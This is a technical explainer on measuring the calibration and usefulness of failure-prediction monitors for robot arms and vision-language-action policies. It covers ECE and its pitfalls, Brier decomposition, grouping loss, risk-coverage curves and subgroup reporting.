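| Above 0.9 | 80 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.05 |

ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of attempts in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |s_b − c_b|,

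where n_b is the number of attempts in bin b, N is the total, s_b is the success rate and c_b is the average confidence. For the cup arm this gives 11/200, or 0.055. The formula discards the direction of each gap, so the result doesn't show that the arm is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the others.

### Bins and small samples

ECE depends on the choice of bins. If engineers put all 200 attempts in one bin, the average confidence is 0.805 and the success rate is 0.77. ECE then falls to 0.035, because the underconfident attempts offset some of the overconfident ones.

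*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) gives an extreme example of how the number of bins can change ECE. Suppose an arm reports 0.49 before every failure and 0.51 before every success, and half of its attempts succeed. With an odd number of equally wide bins, all the attempts fall in the middle bin and ECE is 0. With an even number, a boundary at 0.5 separates the failures from the successes, and ECE is 0.49. *V-ECE* (2026) helps explain the difference. It shows that an estimate of ECE is unbiased if it correctly identifies whether confidence is too high or too low at every confidence level. Binning therefore doesn't bias the estimate when confidence errs in the same direction for all the attempts in a bin.

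Such jumps may be rare in practice. In *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024), Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues added random noise to the outputs of image classifiers, which makes ECE change smoothly. On three standard benchmarks, the smoothed value was nearly identical to ordinary binned ECE. But each benchmark has at least 10,000 test images, and robot engineers seldom have that many attempts.

With few attempts, chance alone produces a large ECE. Suppose every attempt has an 80 per cent chance of success and every confidence is almost exactly 0.8, so calibration is nearly perfect. Some bins will still have more successes than expected and others fewer, and because ECE averages the absolute differences, they don't cancel.

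| Attempts | Average ECE with ten equally full bins | Average ECE with one bin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.045 |
| 500 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.005 |

A monitor tested on 5,000 simulated attempts will therefore look better than the same monitor tested on 50 real ones. Using fewer bins reduces the effect of chance but lets more real errors cancel. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that, without assumptions, no method can reliably estimate the squared version of ECE from a finite sample. The success rate could jump up and down between almost identical confidences, and a finite sample can't rule this out.

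Engineers can estimate how much ECE to expect from chance alone. They keep the recorded confidences, randomly draw a success or failure for each attempt using its confidence as the probability of success, compute ECE, and repeat this a thousand times. For the 200 attempts above, the average would be about 0.04, so the observed 0.055 is weak evidence of miscalibration. This is a special case of what Lane calls consistency resampling. A bootstrap, which resamples the actual attempts with replacement, gives an interval for ECE instead, but the resampling adds more chance variation, which tends to raise ECE.

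### A constant confidence can score zero

A monitor that always reports the average success rate is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is zero apart from sampling error. *JUCAL* (2026) makes this point about classifiers, but adds that a very high ECE still indicates inaccurate confidence.

ECE can mislead people choosing between models. *RCProb* (2026) compares methods that turn a large set of decision trees into simple rules. The method with the lowest ECE had an average confidence of 72.3 per cent and an accuracy of 71.7 per cent. The RCProb method was overconfident, with an average confidence of 91.0 per cent and an accuracy of 86.1 per cent, but it made about half as many mistakes and had a much better Brier score.

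ECE can also hide a large error in the predicted failure rate when failures are rare. If a robot arm reports 99.9 per cent confidence and succeeds 99 per cent of the time, its ECE is only 0.009, but it fails ten times as often as its confidence implies.

### Two regimes whose errors cancel

Suppose the cup arm makes half its attempts at a well-lit table and half at a dim one, and always reports a confidence of 0.8. It succeeds 95 per cent of the time at the well-lit table and 65 per cent at the dim one. Over both tables it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so the pooled ECE is 0, but the ECE at each table is 0.15.

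Neither more bins nor more attempts can reveal the problem, because every attempt has the same confidence. In general, if engineers use the same bins throughout, pooled ECE can't exceed the average of the regimes' ECEs weighted by their numbers of attempts, so pooling can hide calibration errors but can't create them.

The hidden error affects decisions. The earlier rule has the arm call a person whenever its confidence is below 0.9, so it calls every time. This is right at the dim table, but at the well-lit table 19 out of 20 calls are unnecessary.

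### The Brier score and its three parts

For N attempts, the Brier score from the VLAConf comparison is

BS = (1/N) Σ (c_i − y_i)²,

where c_i is the confidence and y_i is the outcome, 1 or 0. The score is lowest on average when each confidence equals the true probability of success, so a constant confidence gets no special advantage.

To see what the score consists of, take all attempts with the same confidence c and let s be their success rate. Writing c − y as (c − s) + (s − y) and squaring gives three terms. The cross term averages to zero because y averages to s, which leaves (c − s)² + s(1 − s). Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, use this two-part form. Averaging over all confidences splits the second part again and gives

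BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average of (c − s)², so zero is best, despite the name. Resolution is the average of (s − s̄)², where s̄ is the overall success rate, and it is large when success rates differ widely between confidence levels. Uncertainty is s̄(1 − s̄), the score for always stating s̄, and depends only on how often the robot succeeds. The split is exact when all attempts in a group share one confidence, and approximate when engineers put different confidences in the same bin.

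For the two tables together, reliability and resolution are both 0 and uncertainty is 0.16, so the Brier score is 0.16. If the confidence were correct at each table, resolution would rise to 0.15² = 0.0225 and the score would fall to 0.1375.

| | Both tables | Well-lit table | Dim table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 95% | 65% |
| ECE with confidence 0.8 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Brier score with confidence 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
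| Brier score with correct confidence | 0.1375 | 0.0475 | 0.2275 |

The pooled score of 0.16 doesn't show whether the confidence is wrong at either table, because an arm that succeeded 80 per cent of the time at both would get the same score with perfect calibration. Separate Brier scores can also mislead. The dim table's score is more than three times that of the well-lit table, but miscalibration adds the same 0.0225 to each. The difference arises because outcomes at the dim table are harder to predict.

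### Grouping loss

The missing 0.0225 is an example of grouping loss. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) divides the Brier score into a calibration loss (the reliability term), a grouping loss and an irreducible loss. The grouping loss is the average variance in the true chance of success among attempts with the same confidence. The irreducible loss is what remains even if every confidence equals the true chance. At the two tables, the true chance is 0.15 above the reported confidence half the time and 0.15 below it the other half, so the variance is 0.0225. If some cups at the dim table are harder to grasp than others, the full grouping loss is larger than 0.0225.

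Recalibrating the pooled confidence doesn't help. A Platt curve gives the same confidence to attempts with the same score, so it can't separate the two tables. The calibrator has to either take the table as an input or use a separate curve for each table.

Nobody knows the true chance of success for a single attempt, but engineers can estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues fit a decision tree on half the data to split each confidence bin into regions, then compare the regions' success rates on the other half. If a bin with a success rate of 70 per cent contains two equally large regions with rates of 60 and 80 per cent, the grouping loss in that bin is at least 0.01. The researchers also subtract the differences expected by chance and the variation caused by wide bins.

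They applied this to 15 image classifiers and found that most had substantial grouping loss on pictures in unusual styles, such as paintings, toys and tattoos, even after recalibration. On ordinary photographs they found little or none. A language model that sorted questions by topic also had grouping loss on topics absent from its training, but not on familiar ones. These were not robots, but the results suggest that pooled calibration is least trustworthy when the inputs are unfamiliar. Engineers who already know the regimes can compare them directly, and need a search only to find unknown subgroups.

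### Calibration in 22 simulated robot settings

Zollo and Zemel measured the calibration of four VLAs on four groups of LIBERO tasks. They also tested OpenVLA at two lower levels of numerical precision on three of the groups, for 22 combinations in total. Each group had ten tasks with 50 starting states per task, or 500 attempts.

All four policies choose each action from a list of discrete options, called tokens, and assign each option a probability. OpenVLA, for example, chooses seven tokens, one per dimension of the movement. Zollo and Zemel measured confidence before the first movement as the average probability of the chosen tokens, without a calibrator. They computed ECE using 12 bins with equal numbers of predictions. The table gives some of their results, and its last column is calculated from the success rates.

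| Policy and task group | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Brier score for always stating the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, different objects | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |
| MolmoAct, different objects | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| UniVLA, different layouts | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| NORA, different objects | 96.0% | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |

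For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, ECE tended to be lower where the policy succeeded more often. UniVLA and NORA showed no such clear pattern. Zollo and Zemel suggest this is because these two models' tokens stand for compressed actions, so the probabilities are less directly related to the robot's movements. The Brier score improved with the success rate for all four policies, but part of that improvement is automatic, because the score's uncertainty term shrinks as success approaches 100 per cent.

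UniVLA's ECE of 0.162 must come mostly from underconfidence, because with a success rate of 97.2 per cent, overconfidence can contribute at most 0.028. A robot that used this confidence directly would call for help too often. ECE alone doesn't distinguish this from overconfidence, which would make the robot call too rarely.

In all 22 combinations, the Brier score was worse than that of a constant confidence equal to the success rate. Poor calibration explains only part of this. Zollo and Zemel also report a version of ECE based on squared gaps, which can be used to calculate the Brier score's reliability term and then estimate its resolution. The estimated resolution is less than 0.01 in every combination. Even a perfect calibrator would therefore have improved little on the constant, because the confidence before the first movement contained hardly any information about which attempts would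 fail.

### Confidence during the attempt

The confidence became more useful once the arm was moving. Zollo and Zemel tracked the confidence of OpenVLA and its 8-bit version on three groups of tasks. In all six combinations of model and task group, both ECE and the Brier score improved sharply until about halfway through the attempt, then levelled off or got worse. The average confidences of successful and failed attempts were usually furthest apart near the middle. UniVLA also improved and then got worse.

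The late decline occurs because the token probabilities measure how sure the policy is of its next movement, and it can be quite sure how to move its arm even after the cup has hit the floor. As with VLAConf, "halfway" depends on when the attempt ended, so a robot still working on the task would need another way to estimate its progress.

Zollo and Zemel also tried averaging the confidence over all steps so far. This improved the Brier score throughout the attempt but generally made ECE worse. Averaging gave failed attempts relatively lower confidence, but the values stayed too high and too close together. To see how the two measures can disagree, suppose a monitor reports 0.9 for the 80 per cent of attempts that succeed and 0.7 for the 20 per cent that fail.

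| Monitor | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always reports 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Reports 0.9 for successes and 0.7 for failures | 0.22 | 0.106 |

The monitor with the worse ECE is far more useful because it separates successes from failures perfectly, and a calibrator can correct its confidence values. The other monitor always outputs the same confidence, so no calibrator can make it distinguish successes from failures.

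In one demonstration, the robot had to put a wine bottle on a rack. Zollo and Zemel considered stopping it only if it was near an object and its confidence was in the lowest tenth for that stage of the task. In one attempt, this rule would have stopped the arm before it knocked the bottle over. In another, confidence started low but recovered before the arm reached the bottle, and the attempt succeeded. The rule would also have stopped some successful attempts, and Zollo and Zemel present it as an illustration, not a tested policy.

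### Other wordings and separate movements

To reduce the effect of wording, Zollo and Zemel generated 20 paraphrases of each instruction and averaged the confidence over them. The robot still acted on the original instruction. Averaging reduced OpenVLA's ECE from 0.088 to 0.053 on tasks with different layouts, from 0.060 to 0.036 with different objects, and from 0.151 to 0.116 with different goals. Its Brier score fell by only 3 to 4 per cent. The other three policies were tested on different layouts only, and their ECE hardly changed.

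With 500 attempts and 12 bins, a perfectly calibrated monitor would have an ECE of 0.04 to 0.05 by chance at these success rates, unless the estimate corrects for this. The two lowest values are therefore about as good as the test could show. The averaged confidence also partly reflects movements that the robot didn't make, because the paraphrases often led OpenVLA to propose a different first movement. All six of its motion tokens matched those for the original instruction in only 10 to 43 per cent of cases.

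Averaging over the dimensions of a movement can hide errors as well. In OpenVLA and MolmoAct, ECE differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions, and no dimension was always the worst. Zollo and Zemel fitted a separate Platt curve to each one and then averaged the results:

c = (1/7) Σ σ(α_d p_d + β_d),

where p_d is the probability of the token chosen for dimension d. They fitted the curves on a random fifth of the attempts and tested them on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. Separate curves consistently gave a lower ECE than a single curve, by almost 20 per cent in some cases. Each fit used 14 parameters and only 100 attempts, though both sets came from the same ten tasks, so the result doesn't show how the curves would work in a new regime.

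All these experiments took place in simulation, mostly under familiar conditions, and each ECE pools ten tasks whose calibration errors could cancel out. Zollo and Zemel warn against treating a low ECE in one setting as a general guarantee.

### Learning confidence from the next step

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues train a separate network to predict success throughout the attempt. The usual method teaches the network to predict the final outcome from every step. They instead use temporal-difference learning, a technique from reinforcement learning, in which each prediction should match the prediction one step later. Only the last one has to match the actual outcome. For an attempt with T steps, the network minimises

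Σ (f_t − f_{t+1})² + (f_T − y)²,

where f_t is the predicted chance of success at step t, the sum runs over all steps but the last, and a slightly older copy of the network supplies f_{t+1}. This can reduce noise. A cup held by the rim may survive one attempt by luck, but the next step's prediction draws on many attempts that passed through similar states.

They tested this on LIBERO and on recorded attempts by two real robot arms, a WidowX and a Franka. The table shows results on tasks left out of training, averaged over 21 random splits of the tasks. Both columns for each measure use the same type of recurrent network and the policy's internal features. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. The constant's Brier score is calculated from the overall success rate.

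| Policy and setting | Brier score: constant | Brier score: usual training | Brier score: temporal difference | ROC-AUC: usual training | ROC-AUC: temporal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.250 | 0.255 | 0.218 | 69% | 65% |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.085 | 0.162 | 0.100 | 68% | 64% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.240 | 0.148 | 0.163 | 86% | 85% |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.146 | 0.172 | 0.097 | 65% | 83% |
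| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.248 | 0.213 | 0.153 | 70% | 71% |
| π0-FAST, Franka | 0.250 | 0.288 | 0.215 | 57% | 68% |

Temporal-difference training improved the Brier score in five of the six settings but ROC-AUC in only three. For OpenVLA and UniVLA on LIBERO, the Brier score improved while the ranking, measured by ROC-AUC, got slightly worse, so the gain probably came from better calibration. The standard deviation of ROC-AUC between splits was 5 to 21 percentage points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Across all the trained predictors, a lower Brier score usually went with a higher ROC-AUC (rank correlation −0.69). Engineers still need both measures, since a threshold depends on the ranking and a cost calculation depends on the probabilities.

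The same study helps explain the weak results from raw token probabilities. On LIBERO tasks left out of training, OpenVLA's average token probability had a ROC-AUC of 48 per cent, no better than guessing. A network trained on the ten highest probabilities for each dimension, with temporal differences, reached 73 per cent and a Brier score of 0.197. The probabilities therefore contain information about success, but extracting it requires labelled outcomes. Raw probabilities can also reflect uncertainty that has no bearing on success. For example, if demonstrators opened and closed an empty gripper at random, the policy will be unsure about the gripper even when it makes no difference to the task.

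The trained network performed poorly on another robot. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained it on OpenVLA's LIBERO attempts and applied it to OpenVLA on the WidowX arm, its ROC-AUC was 54 per cent and its Brier score was 0.413, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always reporting 0.5.

### When ECE is worth reporting

ECE remains popular because it is in the same units as confidence and its reliability diagram shows which confidence levels are miscalibrated. An operator can understand "off by 15 percentage points on average" without knowing what a squared error is. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) keeps ECE despite its flaws because the metric is easy to interpret and allows comparison with earlier work.

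Most of the flaws of expected calibration error matter less when engineers report it separately for each regime, with an interval and the number of attempts. In the example of the two tables, separate reports reveal both errors if there are enough attempts. If the arm succeeds in 19 of 20 attempts at the well-lit table, the 95 per cent interval for its success rate runs from 76 to 99 per cent. With 13 of 20 at the dim table, it runs from 43 to 82 per cent. Both intervals include the reported 80 per cent. With 100 attempts at each table and the same success rates, the intervals narrow to 89–98 per cent and 55–74 per cent, and both exclude 80 per cent.

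Splitting the data also leaves fewer attempts per bin. If engineers divide 500 attempts among ten regimes and use ten bins in each, even perfect calibration gives an average ECE of about 0.13. When a regime has only a few dozen attempts, they should use a single bin and report the average confidence minus the success rate, keeping the sign. A reliability diagram with several bins becomes useful once a regime has a few hundred attempts.

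Engineers should also report ECE alongside a measure that a constant confidence value can't satisfy. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of language models that predict events, reports ECE, the Brier score and ROC-AUC together, with bootstrap intervals. Engineers should compare the monitor's Brier score in each regime with s̄(1 − s̄), the score from always predicting that regime's average success rate, s̄. If the monitor does no better, its confidence is no more useful than that average, however low the ECE.

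## Risk-coverage curves and failures in subgroups

A robot that can decline attempts should fail less often on the ones it accepts. Coverage is the share of attempts the robot accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted attempts that fail. If the cup arm accepts 80 of 100 attempts and 4 of those fail, its coverage is 80 per cent and its selective risk is 5 per cent. A risk-coverage curve shows how the risk changes as a stricter threshold reduces coverage.

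### Building the curve

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits the curve to work by El-Yaniv and Wiener from 2010. For a robot, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the robot with the monitor's stops disabled, so that every attempt has an outcome.
2. Give each attempt one confidence, such as the lowest value it reached before the attempt ended.
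3. Sort the attempts from the highest confidence to the lowest.
4. For each k from 1 to n, accept the first k attempts. Plot the coverage, k/n, on the horizontal axis and the share of failures among those k attempts on the vertical axis.

Suppose the arm makes ten attempts and the 6th, 9th and 10th in the sorted list fail. The risk is zero up to 50 per cent coverage, jumps to 17 per cent at the sixth attempt, falls to 12.5 per cent by the eighth and ends at 30 per cent, the overall failure rate.

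Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed the area under this curve (AURC) as a measure of how well a confidence score ranks cases:

AURC = (1/n) Σ r_k,

where r_k is the risk among the first k attempts. It estimates the average risk for someone who picks the coverage at random, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) points out. The ten attempts give 0.096. A random order would give 0.30 on average, because the expected risk is then the same at every coverage. The best possible order puts all three failures last and gives 0.065. Geifman and colleagues subtract this minimum to get the excess AURC, here 0.031.

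In one example of a risk-coverage curve, a classifier was wrong on 29 per cent of a set of small photographs, but on only 6 per cent of the half with the highest confidence. A monitor that always reports the average success rate has a flat expected curve.

### How much should a confident failure count?

A failure at position j in the sorted list adds (1/n)(1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n) to AURC. With 100 attempts, a failure in first place adds 0.052, while one in 50th place adds 0.007. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC gives the most confident failures far too much weight.

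They replace selective risk with generalised risk, the share of all attempts that the system accepts and gets wrong. The same two failures then add 0.010 and 0.005. The area under the new curve, AUGRC, depends only on the success rate s and the ROC-AUC, A:

AUGRC = (1 − A)s(1 − s) + ½(1 − s)².

Raising either s or A improves AUGRC by lowering it, but doesn't always improve AURC. In one comparison on photographs, Traub and colleagues found that the method with both the higher accuracy and the better ranking had the worse AURC. A handful of its 446 errors, made with very high confidence on pictures with ambiguous or wrong labels, were enough to reverse the result. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six data sets. Robot trials have fewer attempts, so a single success recorded as a failure could have a larger effect.

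AUGRC is most useful for comparing systems with different success rates. When two monitors score the same attempts by the same policy, the success rate s is fixed and AUGRC ranks the monitors exactly as ROC-AUC does. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, therefore doesn't treat AUGRC as a separate check on ROC-AUC.

If risk is a simple count of failures, both areas also treat a dropped paper cup the same as a broken glass. *UtilityBench* (2026), a test for language models, instead gives each wrong answer its own penalty. Other language models estimate these penalties, which range from 0.07 to 105, with a median of 2. Engineers can compute a robot's risk in the same way, using a penalty for each failure in place of the 0 or 1.

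### The deployed threshold is one point on the curve

Within one regime, a Platt curve with α > 0 or any other strictly increasing rescaling leaves the risk-coverage curve and its area unchanged, because it keeps attempts in the same order. The risk-coverage curve and its area measure how well the score ranks attempts, and they don't depend on where engineers set the threshold.

In the earlier bell-curve example, a new camera raised or lowered every score by 1 while the threshold stayed fixed. If 80 per cent of attempts succeed, the original, raised and lowered scores place the threshold at three different points on the same risk-coverage curve.

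| Scores with the new camera | Coverage | Selective risk | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 81% | 6% | 0.028 |
| All rise by 1 | 60% | 2% | 0.028 |
| All fall by 1 | 92% | 14% | 0.028 |

An AUGRC of 0.028 is excellent here, since a perfect ranking would score 0.020 and a random one 0.100. But in the last row, accepted attempts fail more than twice as often as before. Engineers should therefore mark the deployed threshold on every curve they publish and give the coverage and risk there.

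Comparing monitors by the area under the risk-coverage curve can also lead to the wrong choice. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes how a method that does best at coverages of 50 to 70 per cent can have the better area but still be worse at 80 per cent, the coverage at which the system runs. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules, reports coverage at a target risk alongside the area. A packing company could use the same measure by setting the highest acceptable risk and finding which monitor lets the arm do the most work within that limit.

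A risk-coverage curve is unreliable for certifying a threshold that was chosen from it. If engineers try 50 thresholds and keep the one with the lowest measured risk, that risk is low partly by luck. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, recommends fixing the threshold on one set of data and measuring its error rates on another. Exact binomial intervals then hold for each rate that engineers specified beforehand, but not for the best result of a search.

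When regimes are pooled, rescaling the confidence in one regime changes how its attempts rank against those from another. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) notes this for five test sets whose confidences came from separately fitted calibrators. The AURC of the combined set can differ appreciably from the average of the five separate AURCs.

### Good ranking and missed failures in VLA-FAIL

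*VLA-FAIL* shows how much the two kinds of result can differ on real robots. It combines two failure scores. LLMD measures how far the policy's last-layer features are from those in its training data, and ACC measures how much successive action chunks disagree where they overlap. The study compares them with other scores, including ACE, which measures how widely the policy's sampled actions scatter.

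The study measures ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of failures that trigger an alarm. The study also applies a conformal threshold, set at the highest score from 20 successful rollouts. The table gives some results for π0.5.

| Task | Score | Area under the precision-recall curve | Failures caught at the threshold | False alarms at the threshold |
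|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | ACE | 0.60 | 29% | 12% |
| Blocks | LLMD | 0.73 | 3% | 0% |
| Blocks | ACC | 0.95 | 82% | 14% |
| Stack T | LLMD | 0.95 | 53% | 0% |
| Stack T | ACC | 0.95 | 35% | 0% |

On the Blocks task, LLMD ranked the rollouts better than ACE but caught only about a tenth as many failures. The reported rates are consistent with 33 failures and 22 successes, so LLMD missed 32 of the 33 failures. A random score gets an area under the risk-coverage curve equal to the failure rate, so areas are hard to compare across tasks with different failure rates. Even within one task, Stack T, LLMD and ACC had the same area but caught quite different shares of the failures.

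*VLA-FAIL* treats the results at the threshold as less reliable for comparing methods, since one unusual calibration rollout can determine them. That is a good reason for researchers to publish areas under the curve, but those areas don't help an operator whose robot uses that threshold. The area of 0.73 suggests that a lower LLMD threshold might work better, but anyone who uses these 33 failures to choose one needs new failures to test it.

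Neither the area nor the recall depends on when an alarm sounds, so *VLA-FAIL* adds a penalised detection time. This is the fraction of a failed rollout that has passed when the first alarm sounds, or 1 if there is no alarm. The paper averages it over failures at each level of precision and takes the area under the resulting curve. On altered LIBERO tasks with X-VLA, ACC had a better precision-recall area than LLMD (0.96 against 0.87), but LLMD did better on detection time (0.20 against 0.27, where lower is better).

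### A new camera hidden in the average

Suppose engineers test the cup arm 100 times with its familiar camera and 100 times with a new one, using the same threshold.

| | Accepted | Accepted attempts that fail | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar camera | 90 of 100 | 3 | 90% | 3.3% |
| New camera | 85 of 100 | 30 | 85% | 35.3% |

In operation, 95 per cent of attempts use the familiar camera. If camera g supplies a share π_g of attempts and has coverage a_g and selective risk r_g, the pooled risk is

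R = Σ π_g a_g r_g / Σ π_g a_g.

Here the overall risk is (0.95 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.30)/(0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.85), or 4.8 per cent. An operator with a limit of 5 per cent would see no problem, although the risk with the new camera is 35 per cent and that camera accounts for about a third of all accepted failures. Coverage is little help in spotting the problem, because the arm accepts 85 per cent of attempts with the new camera and 90 per cent otherwise.

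The pooled risk also depends on each camera's share of the attempts. If the new camera's share grows to 20 per cent, the pooled risk rises to 9.4 per cent without any change in the policy, the monitor or either camera. In the 200 test attempts, which were split equally between the cameras, the pooled risk is 19 per cent. None of these figures is the risk at a table with the new camera.

A separate curve for the new camera shows whether a stricter threshold would help. If the 30 failures have the lowest confidences among the 85 accepted attempts, accepting only the other 55 removes all the failures. If the failures are spread evenly across the confidence ranking, the risk stays near 35 per cent at any coverage, and engineers need a better score or a better policy.

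A stricter threshold can even lower accuracy within a group. With the new camera, successful grasps might look unfamiliar and get low confidence, while attempts that close the gripper beside the cup get high confidence. Raising the threshold would then remove mostly successes. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that declining uncertain cases generally improves average accuracy but can widen the gaps between groups, which go unnoticed unless accuracy is measured separately for each group. It also found that declining cases can work well if the model starts out equally accurate across groups. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) found a similar widening gap when predicting numbers, with errors shrinking for the majority group and growing for the minority as coverage fell.

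When a policy improves, the monitor can miss fewer failures overall but a larger share of those that occur. Suppose a policy fails in 40 of 200 attempts and the monitor misses 10 of those failures. After retraining, the policy fails in 10 of 200 attempts and the monitor misses 5. Missed failures have fallen from 5 to 2.5 per cent of all attempts, but the monitor now misses half of the failures instead of a quarter. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) studies this problem with vision-language models that judge whether a robot has succeeded, and recommends reporting both rates. Operators can use the share of all attempts to estimate how much damage to expect, and the share of failures to check whether the monitor still recognises them.

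### Reporting results by group

Engineers should list the groups before they see any outcomes. Natural choices are camera, gripper, object type, wording and site, along with combinations they have reason to worry about, such as glasses seen through the new camera. For each group, they should publish the number of attempts, acceptances and accepted failures, with an interval for the risk. For the familiar camera, 3 failures in 90 accepted attempts give a 95 per cent interval of 0.7 to 9.4 per cent. For the new one, 30 in 85 give 25 to 46 per cent. These intervals are far apart, so 100 attempts per camera are enough to establish that the new camera has a higher risk.

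The worst group's result should be reported alongside the average, but when there are many groups it overstates that group's true risk. If 20 groups each have 40 accepted attempts and a true risk of 5 per cent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one group will have five or more failures, a rate of at least 12.5 per cent. Small groups produce the most extreme rates for the same reason that they give unreliable thresholds.

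Statisticians correct for multiple comparisons by requiring stronger evidence for each one. Traub and colleagues use Holm's method when they compare confidence scores. It sorts the p-values of m comparisons, tests the smallest against 0.05/m and the next against 0.05/(m − 1), and stops at the first one that is too large. With 20 groups, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0025 to count as significant. The corresponding adjustment widens confidence intervals. For a group with no failures in 40 accepted attempts, the upper bound on the risk rises from 7 per cent to 14 per cent if all 20 bounds have to hold together.

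Before engineers report that a particular camera is worse, they should correct the test for the number of cameras they compared, or run new attempts with that camera. When they are only searching for possible failures, they should investigate suspicious groups without waiting for a corrected test, because missing a bad group is usually worse than running a few extra trials.

Engineers don't need to correct for testing several groups if they approve a threshold only when every group's own upper bound on the failure rate is below the limit. A wrong approval would require a group whose true failure rate is above the limit to pass, and a one-sided 95 per cent bound allows this at most 5 per cent of the time. However, each group needs enough data to pass on its own. With a limit of 5 per cent, that means at least 59 accepted attempts per group, even if none fail.

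### Finding regions that nobody named

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, search the inputs for miscalibrated regions without a list of groups. They define a miscalibration field,

δ(x) = E[Y − C | X = x],

where C is the confidence and Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The field is negative where a model is overconfident and positive where it is underconfident. Unlike the grouping loss, it keeps the direction of the error.

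A single outcome says little about δ(x), so the method averages the differences between outcome and confidence over similar inputs:

δ̂(x) = Σ K(x, x_i)(y_i − c_i) / Σ K(x, x_i), with K(x, x_i) = exp(−‖z(x) − z(x_i)‖² / σ²).

A small neural network computes z(x), a list of features that determines which inputs count as similar. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train it to maximize the average of δ̂². If a neighbourhood mixes overconfident and underconfident cases, their errors cancel and δ̂ is near zero, so the network learns to separate them.

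One synthetic test used 10,000 points from three clusters. The model's confidence was right in the first cluster, but the true log odds of success were 1 higher than stated in the second and 1 lower in the third. These errors cancelled, so the overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect. The method did not see the cluster labels, but the field it recovered had a correlation of 0.95 with the true field on held-out points.

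They then applied it to 12 language models on four data sets, three of exam questions and one in which the model predicts which of two replies a person preferred. They measured a smoothed version of ECE on all the test data and in the worse of the two regions the method had marked, one as overconfident and the other as underconfident. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and data set, the error was at least 0.06 higher in that region than on all the test data, and these regions contained 41 per cent of the test examples on average. For Qwen3-8B on the preference data, the difference was 0.132, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.116 to 0.148.

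#### What stops the method from fitting noise

A flexible network could make the average of δ̂² large by giving every training example its own neighbourhood, but each δ̂ would then equal one example's random error. To prevent this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar penalise neighbourhoods whose total weight is below 20. They choose the remaining settings by checking whether adding δ̂ to the confidence improves the Brier score on validation data, and measure the regions on a third set. Neighbours always come from the training data, so the estimate for a test example never depends on that example's outcome.

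They also shuffled the outcomes in the training and validation data and reran the whole search 20 times for each of six combinations. The difference fell from 0.117 to zero in one combination, from 0.124 to 0.025 in another, and from 0.135 to 0.063 for Qwen3-8B. Runs with different random seeds gave similar fields, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.98. These checks support the large differences well. The count of 18 is less certain because its cut-off of 0.06 is no higher than the shuffled result for Qwen3-8B, and 42 combinations were not tested with shuffled outcomes.

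The method could be applied to robot attempts, which also either succeed or fail, but the study didn't include any. The study's data sets had between 12,000 and 193,000 labelled examples. With an 80 per cent success rate, an average over only 20 attempts has a standard error of 9 percentage points, which is too large to reliably detect a difference of 6 points. Engineers could run the search on many simulated attempts, add any region it finds to their list of groups, and test that group on the real robot.

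### Choosing diagnostics

The measures in the table need different labels. Selective risk at the deployed threshold needs only the outcomes of accepted attempts, which ordinary operation supplies. Measuring false alarms, missed failures and the full curve requires trials with the stops disabled.

| Diagnostic | What it detects | What it misses | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability diagram and ECE | Confidence that differs from the success rate | Confidence that can't tell successes from failures, and opposite errors that cancel | Outcomes of a few hundred attempts per regime |
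| Brier score compared with a constant | Confidence that is no more useful than the average success rate | Whether calibration or ranking is at fault | Outcomes of all attempts |
| ROC-AUC, AURC or AUGRC | A score that ranks attempts badly | A threshold in the wrong place | Outcomes of all attempts, including those the robot would decline |
| Coverage and selective risk at the deployed threshold | Too many refusals, or too many failures among accepted attempts | Whether the refusals were necessary | Outcomes of accepted attempts |
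| False-alarm and missed-failure rates | Which kind of error the threshold makes | How often an alarm is right when the failure rate changes | Outcomes of all attempts, with enough failures |
| Penalised detection time | Alarms that come late | Whether a late alarm still left time to prevent damage | Outcomes, and the time of each alarm |
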